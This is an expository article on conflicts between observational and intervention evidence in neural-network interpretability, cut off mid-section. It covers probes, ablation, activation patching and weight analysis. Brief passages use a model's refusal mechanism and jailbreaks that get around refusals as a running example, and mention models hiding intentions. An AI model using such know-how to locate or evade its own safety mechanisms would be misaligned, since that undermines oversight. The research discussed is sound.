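# Conflicts between observational and intervention evidence in neural network interpretability

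## Two ways to study a component, and how their results can disagree

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training on data sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine those steps. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not write the resulting program and cannot simply read it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers most need to look inside a model when its outputs alone cannot answer the question, as when the model hides an intention or someone has to show that it lacks a certain capability.

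Researchers usually study one component of a network at a time, such as a single neuron, a layer or a direction in the space of the network's internal values, and ask what it contributes to some behavior. They can gather observational evidence by running the network on ordinary inputs and recording the component's activations (the values it takes on a given input), or by examining its weights. They can also intervene by changing the component's value in the middle of a run and seeing what happens to the output. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that observation shows what information is present in a network but not whether the network uses it. Interventions have problems too, and the two kinds of evidence sometimes contradict each other about the same component.

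### What a transformer does with a text

Most of this research is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a text and scores every possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often with about 50,000 entries. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text. This vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

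That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running sum from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless some layer deletes it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after the last of $L$ layers is

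$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are what the two halves of each layer have added. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns $h_L$ at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a further function turns the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, one can ask of each term how much it added to a given score.

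The MLP half of a layer (a multi-layer perceptron, the ordinary kind of neuron block) works on each token's stream separately. Only the attention half moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads that run side by side. For every token, a head computes how much to draw on that token and on each earlier one; these shares sum to one and make up the head's attention pattern, $A$. If $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, the head adds to the stream at token $i$ the vector

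$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x\right).$$

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there.

An example is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head attends from the second "cat" to "sat", the token after the first "cat", and raises the score of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it can find the right place only because a head in an earlier layer has written into each token's stream which token came before it.

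### Observing a component

A head's attention pattern is the easiest thing to look at, because anyone can plot it as a grid of tokens against tokens. The plot shows where the head draws information from, but not what information it carries over or whether any later layer uses it. Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where familiar phrases cannot produce the same behavior.

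Weight analysis needs no input. Multiplying a head's OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how each token the head might attend to would affect the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues did this for a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and found that 10 of its 12 heads were largely copying, meaning that attending to a group of tokens raised the scores of that same group. Their test used the table's eigenvalues, and they call it strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can pass it and still lower the scores of some tokens the head attends to. Weight analysis can describe what a component would do to any given input, but not how often that input occurs.

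A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property $y$ from the activations $h$ at one place in the network. A linear probe has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned in training and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable from those activations. Barez and colleagues list several reasons why this doesn't show that the network uses the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing. The probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, or, if it is powerful enough, may fit noise. Researchers can guard against some of these errors with a control task, where they train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. A large difference strengthens the evidence that the activations hold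 the property, but doesn't show whether later layers use it.

With a probe the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, avoids this. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large learned set. In its standard form it minimizes

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

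where $z$ lists how strongly each direction is active, $D$ rebuilds the activation from that list, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many directions. The learned directions are SAE features, and people or other models label them by reading the texts that activate them most. A feature's activity measures how much of that direction the activation contains, given this particular decomposition. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in the field, notes what one has to grant before treating the features as the model's own units: that the SAE has recovered the model's real set of directions and no arbitrary rotation of it, that each feature stands for one concept, and that no feature splits into simpler ones.

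### Changing a component

Ablation takes away a component's contribution by overwriting its value. Write $M_A(x, a)$ for the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when component $A$ holds the value $a$ in place of its ordinary value $A(x)$. In this notation Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the three common variants:

- Zero ablation computes $M_A(x, 0)$. It measures what the output loses when the component adds nothing.
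- Mean ablation computes $M_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$, with the component's average over a set of reference inputs $X'$. It measures what the output loses when the component stops varying with the input.
- Resample ablation computes $M_A(x, A(X'))$, with the component's value on another input drawn at random. It measures what the output loses when the component carries information about the wrong input.

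*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and that a component that normally has a large value is in an unusual state at zero. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that any replacement value can do. It deletes information that later layers needed, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also "spoof" those layers, so that they respond as if the input were a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training (an off-distribution state).

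Activation patching is more selective. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second, except that one component receives its saved value from the first. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually measure the change with the logit difference, which here is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome".

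Activations can also be copied the other way, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, to test whether this breaks the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Neither result implies the other, because restoring the answer shows that the patched activations were sufficient to bring it back in the Colosseum run, while breaking it shows that the activations they replaced were necessary to keep it in the Eiffel Tower run.

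Steering adds a vector to an activation $h$ instead of replacing the activation. The researcher chooses a direction $v$, often the average activation on texts that show a behavior minus the average on texts that do not, and runs the model with $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$. The researcher then measures how much the behavior changes as $\alpha$ grows. A probe's direction can also serve as $v$, so a researcher can find a direction by observation and then test it by intervention.

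### Direct and total effect

How large an intervention's effect is depends on what the rest of the network may do in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take their definitions from the theory of causal inference. Let $Y$ be the output score, $Z$ the component, $z'$ its new value, and let $\text{do}(\cdot)$ mark a value that the experimenter imposes. With the input held fixed,

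$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) - Y,$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\text{do}(Z = z',\ M = m)) - Y,$$

where $M$ stands for all the other components and $m$ for the values they had in the original run. For the total effect, later components react to the change. For the direct effect, the experimenter holds them still.

A component can have a direct effect on the output but no total effect. Suppose one component writes the value $u$ to the output, and a later component reads it and writes $-u$, so the output is 0. Setting the first component to zero while holding the second fixed changes the output to $-u$, so the direct effect is $-u$. If the second is recomputed instead, it also writes 0, the output stays at 0, and the total effect is 0. McGrath and colleagues call this case erasure and use it as a simplified model of what some MLP layers do.

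In a transformer, measuring the direct effect takes little extra computation. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can run the model normally and replace the head's output with its ablated version only at the end, as *Successor Heads* (2023) does. In practice, this is close to observing a component's output and converting it into scores. Measuring the total effect requires intervening during the run and recomputing all later layers. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias, was an early application of these concepts to language models.

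McGrath and colleagues expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, since ablating the layer should also disrupt the components that depend on it. They measured both effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts that call for a fact. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, largely because of self-repair, in which later components offset part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair as the gap between the two effects.

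### A network of three units

Observational and intervention evidence can conflict even in a network small enough to check by hand. In one such network, the input $x$ is 0 or 1, and three units, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each copy $x$. The output is 1 if $a + b$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, so nothing uses $c$.

| Test | Unit a | Unit b | Unit c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to predict x from the unit | always right | always right | always right |
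| x = 1, set the unit to 0 | output stays 1 | output stays 1 | output stays 1 |
| x = 0, patch in the value 1 | output becomes 1 | output becomes 1 | output stays 0 |

The probe correctly finds $x$ in all three units, so it can't distinguish $a$, which the network uses, from $c$, which it ignores. Ablating one unit at a time can't distinguish them either. When $x$ is 1, setting $a$ to zero leaves the output unchanged because $b$ still supplies the 1 that the output needs, and setting $c$ to zero leaves it unchanged because nothing reads $c$. Ablating $a$ and $b$ together changes the output to 0, but a researcher would have to suspect that they substitute for each other or else test every pair. Three units have only three pairs, but thousands of components have millions.

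Patching distinguishes $a$ from $c$. When $x$ is 0, all three units hold 0. Setting $a$ to the value it has when $x$ is 1 raises the sum to 1 and changes the output, but doing the same to $c$ has no effect.

Patching can also miss a component that setting activations to zero would detect, so it is not the better test in general. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the structure above as an OR gate and contrast it with an AND gate, in which the output needs both inputs. Raising the small network's threshold from 1 to 2 turns it into an AND gate. Setting $a$ to zero when $x$ is 1 then changes the output, while patching a 1 into $a$ when $x$ is 0 does nothing, because $b$ is still 0. Real transformers contain both structures. Backup heads behave like an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate. Observation can also give the right answer in this network, because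 reading the weights is enough to see that no connection leads from $c$ to the output. This is much harder to see in a large model, where a component's influence can run through dozens of later layers.

### Four forms of conflict

Researchers first encountered the conflict of a signal without an effect, where observation points to a component but changing it makes no difference. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how early work treated attention patterns as explanations of a model's behavior, until Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, showed in 2019 that drastically altering the patterns could leave the predictions unchanged. Both $a$ and $c$ in the small network show this conflict when $x$ is 1. It can therefore mean either that the signal was unused or that another component compensated for its loss.

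In the reverse case, changing part of the network changes its behavior, yet nothing suggests that the network works through that part on ordinary inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a subspace of the activations can change behavior by switching on a dormant pathway instead of the one that carries the feature. We can reproduce this in the small network by adding a fourth unit $d$ that is 0 on every input and making the output 1 if $a + b + d$ is at least 1. A probe on $d$ finds nothing because $d$ never varies, but steering $d$ up to 1 turns the output on.

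An effect opposite to the one the signal suggests is more puzzling. Zhang and Nanda found an example in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". One head in the first layer attends from the second "John" to the first and so signals that the name is a repeat. Earlier work had concluded that this helps the model choose the other name. But when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vector for the second "John", then patched the head's clean output back in, the head appeared to hurt the answer. They found that the head's usual attention had largely disappeared under the noise, and they suspect that the noise broke the mechanism they were trying to measure. The negative result did not appear when they corrupted the prompt by swapping in the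 other name instead, so the noise is the more likely cause, though they call their evidence tentative.

In the same experiments, two interventions gave different results. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, swapping names identified one of the three heads that copy the answer to the output and neither of the two that detect repeated names, while adding noise identified none of the copying heads and one of the heads that detect repeats. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, patching MLP layers after adding noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak after swapping one subject for another.

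Different ablation methods also give different results. Li and Janson looked for the constant replacement that least damages the model's predictions. Like zero, the mean or a random sample, this constant carries no information about the current input, so any additional loss under the usual methods comes from the replacement value itself. On GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, for the median component, the least damaging constant caused 11 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 percent of the loss under resample ablation and 33 percent of the loss under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the loss under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement rather than from removing information.

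The three-unit network shows how such a disagreement arises. Suppose $x$ is 0 and 1 equally often, so each unit has a mean of 0.5. Zero ablation of $a$ and $b$ together makes the output 0 on every input, which is wrong when $x$ is 1. Mean ablation of both gives $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, which meets the threshold, so the output is 1 on every input, which is wrong when $x$ is 0. Both methods remove all information about $x$ from the two units, but their results differ on which behavior the units support.

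Some results depend less on the choice of method. *Successor Heads* studies heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday, and compares one such head's role in this task with its role in others. The head's figure for succession was 33 percent by direct effect with resample ablation, 30 percent by total effect with resample ablation, and 27 percent by total effect with mean ablation. With each method, the figure for succession was well above that for any other task.

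## The view that interventions should decide

One answer to such conflicts is that the intervention should win whenever the question is whether a model uses a component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* takes this position on attention heads: attention plots are a good source of hypotheses, but confirming one requires removing or changing the head. The reasoning is simple. Someone who looks at a head's attention and concludes that the model relies on it has in effect made a prediction, namely that the output would suffer without the head. If a researcher removes the head and the output doesn't suffer, something is wrong with that conclusion, however convincing the plot. (Self-repair complicates this, since another component may have covered the loss.)

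The view draws heavily on two disputes among natural language processing researchers around 2019, one over attention and one over probes. Both were about models that are now obsolete, but the arguments have carried over to transformers with little change.

### The dispute over attention

When Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), researchers often presented a plot of attention weights over a text as the reason for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace tested whether the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction. Their models were simpler than transformers. A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries a running state, produced one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors using weights that sum to one, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

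If attention weights explain the prediction, they should at least agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a small change in each word. They used a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation ranged from -0.02 to 0.49 across datasets and classes. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the average rose to between 0.50 and 0.79.

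They also intervened. Keeping the word vectors and the final layer fixed, they overwrote the weights $\alpha$ and recomputed the prediction $\hat{y}$. In one version they shuffled the weights at random. In another they searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|\hat{y}_i(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}_i(\alpha)\right| \le \epsilon,$$

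where JSD (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures the distance between two distributions and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification. Such weights often existed. In one negative film review the model attended mainly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the output at 0.01, still firmly negative, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of 0.006. There were exceptions. When a model judged from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention did change the verdict, probably because a few words settle the matter.

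In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others to sum to one again, and reran the final layer. The rescaling kept the average vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is evidence for the claim. But on their four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 percent of test documents.

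Serrano and Smith then removed items from the top of a ranking downward until the predicted class changed. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half the test documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. The likely reason for the difference is that a recurrent network spreads information across positions, so the vector at "waste" no longer represents only the word "waste". The same is true of a transformer after its first attention layer. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which is a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

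Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected the argument from altered weights. In a working model, a trained component computes the attention weights, and the other layers have learned alongside it. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any model would produce them. Other weights may give the same prediction, but this does not show that the actual ones played no part, and attention may be one explanation among several.

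To support this, they first tested models with all attention weights forced to be equal. On two news datasets, these models scored 0.960 and 0.934 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.964 and 0.942 for ordinary models. These tasks hardly need attention, so altering it there proves nothing. Next they succeeded in training whole models to copy an ordinary model's predictions while attending differently. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906 with clearly different attention, against 0.902 for the original. But for the same change in prediction, this training could not shift attention as far as Jain and Wallace had by hand. Finally, they imposed fixed attention weights on a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with weights from the ordinary model, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to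 attend differently. The ordinary model's attention had therefore picked out words that are useful in themselves.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply refutes the claim that attention is arbitrary. It is weaker evidence against the view that interventions should decide, because three of their four tests also change the attention and measure the effect on the predictions. They disputed which changes are fair. They also conceded that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be wary of relying on attention, since they too had found models that attend differently but make similar predictions. Some later work treats attention as an explanation and also tests it by intervention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation, and supports it by deleting the most attended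 sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

### The dispute over probes

The first worry about probes was that a good score might reflect what the probe had learned in its own training rather than what the model's activations contain. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to label each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

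On ELMo, a recurrent language model, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real task and 92.8 percent on the control, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the hidden-layer probe's score was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

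*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to using the control task as one. In the control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, though in English it can be either. The best strategy is therefore pure memorization, and the task no longer resembles language. Researchers still use controls of this kind, adapted to the case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

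Control tasks don't show whether the model uses what a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting what the probe found and checking whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe with weights $W_1$ to predict a property from the activations $h$, then projected $h$ onto the directions that don't affect this probe's output, using a matrix $P_1$ for which $W_1 P_1 h = 0$. They trained a new probe on the result, removed its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

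The experiment removed each property from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words in a text. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after random removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
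| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

BERT most clearly uses coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered its word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by fewer than five. The observational and intervention evidence conflict for phrase boundaries. A probe finds them easily, yet BERT predicts words slightly better without them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them. The result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden, as in BERT's training. When it was, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 points, more than random removal did. So BERT makes little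 use of phrase boundaries at the last layer, though perhaps some.

The first row is harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and removing as many at random does nearly as much harm. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, but they compared only six properties and could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a property can be decodable without mattering to the output, because one clear case is enough to show this.

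### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The 2019 and 2020 experiments show that inferring use from observation sometimes fails. Shruti Joshi and colleagues, in *Position*, argue more generally that observation is the wrong kind of evidence for claims about use. They rely on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions of association (whether two things go together), intervention (whether changing one changes the other) and counterfactuals (whether a particular outcome would have been different). Evidence about one level does not establish a claim about the next.

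The running example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests. Let $y = 1$ if the model refuses, and let $h$ be its activations at some layer.

- Association asks whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, that is, whether the activations predict refusal. A yes means that refusal is decodable from this layer. It doesn't mean that the layer computes refusal.
- Intervention asks how $p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$, the refusal rate when the researcher sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$, compares with the ordinary rate. A difference means that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't mean that this is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the model's refusals).
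- A counterfactual question concerns one prompt $x_0$ on which the model did comply with a harmful request: which $\tilde{h}$ would have made it refuse? An answer holds for that run and need not carry over to other prompts.

A probe that predicts refusal perfectly leaves the intervention question open, because an earlier layer might encode something else that influences both the probed activations and the refusal. The three-unit network of the previous section, in which every unit copies $x$ but nothing reads $c$, shows this in numbers. If $x$ is 0 and 1 equally often,

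$$p(y = 1 \mid c = 1) = 1, \qquad p(y = 1 \mid \text{do}(c := 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2} = p(y = 1).$$

Seeing $c$ at 1 makes the output certain, while setting it to 1 has no effect. For $a$, both probabilities are 1.

The strongest argument for this view is that a probe can correctly detect information in a network without showing that the network uses it. If an ablation then finds no effect, the probe's result is no reason to doubt that finding, so intervention evidence should overrule the probe on questions of use.

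The step from intervention to counterfactual is less clear for neural networks than for the subjects to which Pearl's ladder is usually applied. A researcher can apparently see what would have happened by rerunning a model on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot see how the same patient would have fared without the treatment. Joshi and colleagues still regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present, because one must also specify what stays fixed, and they leave open when activation patching gives the counterfactual answer. The choice of what to hold fixed can change the result, as the difference between direct and total effects shows.

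In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged each claim partly by its verb, treating "encodes", for example, as potentially causal, so the figure measures loose wording as much as mistaken belief, as they acknowledge. Loose wording also appeared in intervention studies. Papers that had used activation patching described their results as "the" circuit for a behavior when they had shown only that one set of components could produce it.

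### Two cases from 2026

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that works on tables instead of text. Given rows with known answers, TabPFN-2.5 predicts the answer for a new row. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that move information between the columns of a row. To measure how focused a head is, the researchers used the entropy of its attention, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

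$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log F} \sum_{k=1}^{F} A_k \log A_k,$$

averaged over samples and positions, where $A_k$ is the share of attention on the $k$th of $F$ blocks of columns. A value of 0 means that all attention goes to one block, and 1 means that it is spread evenly.

On a table where the answer was $a \cdot b + c$, two of the three heads in the first layer were equally focused, each with an entropy of 0.22. Ablating one of them shifted the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, while ablating the other had almost no effect. The larger shift was about five times the largest effect of either of the other two heads at any layer, and it barely changed with sample size (0.078 with 64 samples and 0.076 with 512).

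So a head with focused attention is not necessarily important, at least in this model. But entropy is crude observational evidence, because it measures how concentrated the attention is, not which columns receive it. The two heads may have attended to different columns or produced different outputs. Gupta and colleagues did not plot the attention itself, and they tested only two artificial datasets.

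Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared much richer observations with ablation in 17 language models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. After three solved examples, the models saw a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which follows the pattern AAABAAA, and had to supply the next word, here "risk". In every model the researchers found "novelty heads", which attend to the item that appears only once. These heads seem likely to matter, because that item is also the right answer in five of the eight patterns, and in all 17 models the heads' attention correlated with where people looked when they solved the same puzzles.

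The researchers ranked all heads by how closely their attention matched this profile, zeroed them from the top down, and compared the damage with that of removing the same number of random heads. They repeated this with heads ranked by the estimated effect of patching them from intact prompts into scrambled ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 71.5 percent with all heads in place. Removing 800 of its 5,120 heads lowered accuracy to 63.5 percent for the top novelty heads, below 50 percent in the median random case, and zero for the top heads by patching.

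The other models followed the same pattern on average. Removing the 12.5 percent of heads ranked highest by patching lowered performance by 42.6 points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads never lowered performance by more than 0.3 points beyond random removal, and at 30 percent of heads it lowered performance by 14 points less. Looking more closely at where heads attend would not have identified the critical heads either, because the heads ranked highest by patching also attended to the distinctive item in the five patterns where it is the answer.

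Novelty heads may still contribute to the model's performance. The random sets matched them in number but not in layer, so part of the difference may come from where the heads sit in the network. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads, matched as closely as possible by layer to a group of heads that attend to repeated items. Performance fell by 15 points, compared with 5.5 when they removed the other group. They add that other heads may compensate for the ones removed. A ranking based on one intervention also has some advantage when it is tested with another. The study does establish that a head's attention profile, even one that matches human gaze, is a poor guide to how much the model's performance depends on that head.

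### What an intervention can support

Proponents of this view accept that intervention evidence is narrow. Joshi and colleagues write out what a successful patching experiment establishes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[p(y \mid \text{do}(h_S := \tilde{h}_S), x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[p(y \mid x)\right].$$

Setting the components $S$ to the values $\tilde{h}_S$ changes the output, on average over prompts $x$ drawn from $p$. The researcher chose the components, the values and the prompts, and the result may not hold if any of them is changed.

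In TabPFN, changing the values was enough to alter which heads seemed important. One head in the first layer stood out under ablation. Under patching, all three heads had peak effects of similar size (0.196 to 0.228 standard deviations), and that head peaked at layer 6 instead of layer 0. On the second dataset, patching clean values into two of the heads at late layers moved the prediction further from the right answer. Researchers who call a head important therefore have to say which intervention they used.

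The choice of prompts matters most for safety. Suppose a researcher finds a change that makes a model refuse every harmful request in a test set. This is good evidence that the change works on similar requests, but an average over the test prompts does not show that it will also stop a jailbreak no one has written yet. The result also does not show that the change acts through the mechanism the model normally uses to refuse, or that no other set of components would have worked as well.

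## The view that weights and ordinary activity can outweigh an intervention

An intervention shows a component's effect only on the prompts where a researcher tries it. The model's weights are the same for every input, so a correct account of what a component's weights compute also applies to text that nobody has tried, including new jailbreaks. This is the main reason to trust weight analysis over an intervention in some cases.

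Another reason is that interventions usually target one task. Ablating a head on sentences about two people, for example, measures only what the head contributes to those sentences. A researcher who names the head after that result may be describing a small part of what it does. The researcher can correct the name by recording the head's activity on all kinds of text, without any intervention.

### Reading a head's role from its weights

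To read a head's QK and OV circuits, let $x_i$ be the residual stream at the token from which the head attends (the query) and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier token (the key). The QK circuit gives this pair the score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

Leaving aside later layers and a rescaling step, attending to token $j$ with share $A_{ij}$ changes the output scores through the OV circuit by

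$$A_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V,$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding.

To say what the head responds to, one has to split $x_i$ and $x_j$ into meaningful parts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with SAE features. If $f_a$ and $f_b$ are feature directions, and $q_a$ and $k_b$ are their strengths at the query and the key, the score becomes

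$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} q_a\, k_b \left(f_a^\top W_{QK}\, f_b\right),$$

plus terms for whatever the SAE fails to capture. The number in brackets depends only on the weights and the feature directions, so it is the same on every input. The strengths $q_a$ and $k_b$ come from a particular run. A large positive number in brackets means that the head tends to attend from tokens with feature $a$ to tokens with feature $b$, unless some other token scores higher.

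Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used this method in *HeadVis* to study single heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. In a poem, one head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query feature that contributed most represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. In the OV circuit, the leading pair linked "this token is a line break" to "predict a line break". The QK circuit therefore finds the rhyme, and the OV circuit copies what came after it, as in an ordinary induction head.

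Sometimes the matrix $W_{QK}$ alone is informative. If $v$ is an eigenvector of $W_{QK}$ with length 1 and eigenvalue $\lambda$, a query and a key that both equal $v$ get the score $v^\top W_{QK}\, v = \lambda$. Positive eigenvalues thus favor attention between things that match, and negative ones disfavor it. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the color was right, and another group did so when it was wrong. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tended to be positive in the first group and negative in the second. The researchers also tested their account by steering. When they weakened "yellow" and added "red" in what the heads read at the query, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

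Some findings from weights do not hold for every input. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by making the QK product depend on the positions of the two tokens. A pairwise score alone does not determine how much attention a head gives a token, because that also depends on the scores of the other tokens in the context.

### A head that lowers the right answer

Copy suppression is perhaps the best example of weight analysis correcting a conclusion from a narrow task. Studies of GPT-2 small on the sentences with two names had found that head 7 in layer 10 lowers the score of the correct name, which suggested that the head hinders the model. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ablated the head on ordinary web text and found that the head improves the model's predictions there.

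Their explanation is that earlier layers tend to predict words that have already occurred. After "All's fair in love and", these layers predict "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely. In the sentences with two names, the repeated word that earlier layers predict is correct, but the head still lowers its score.

McDougall and colleagues read this from two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

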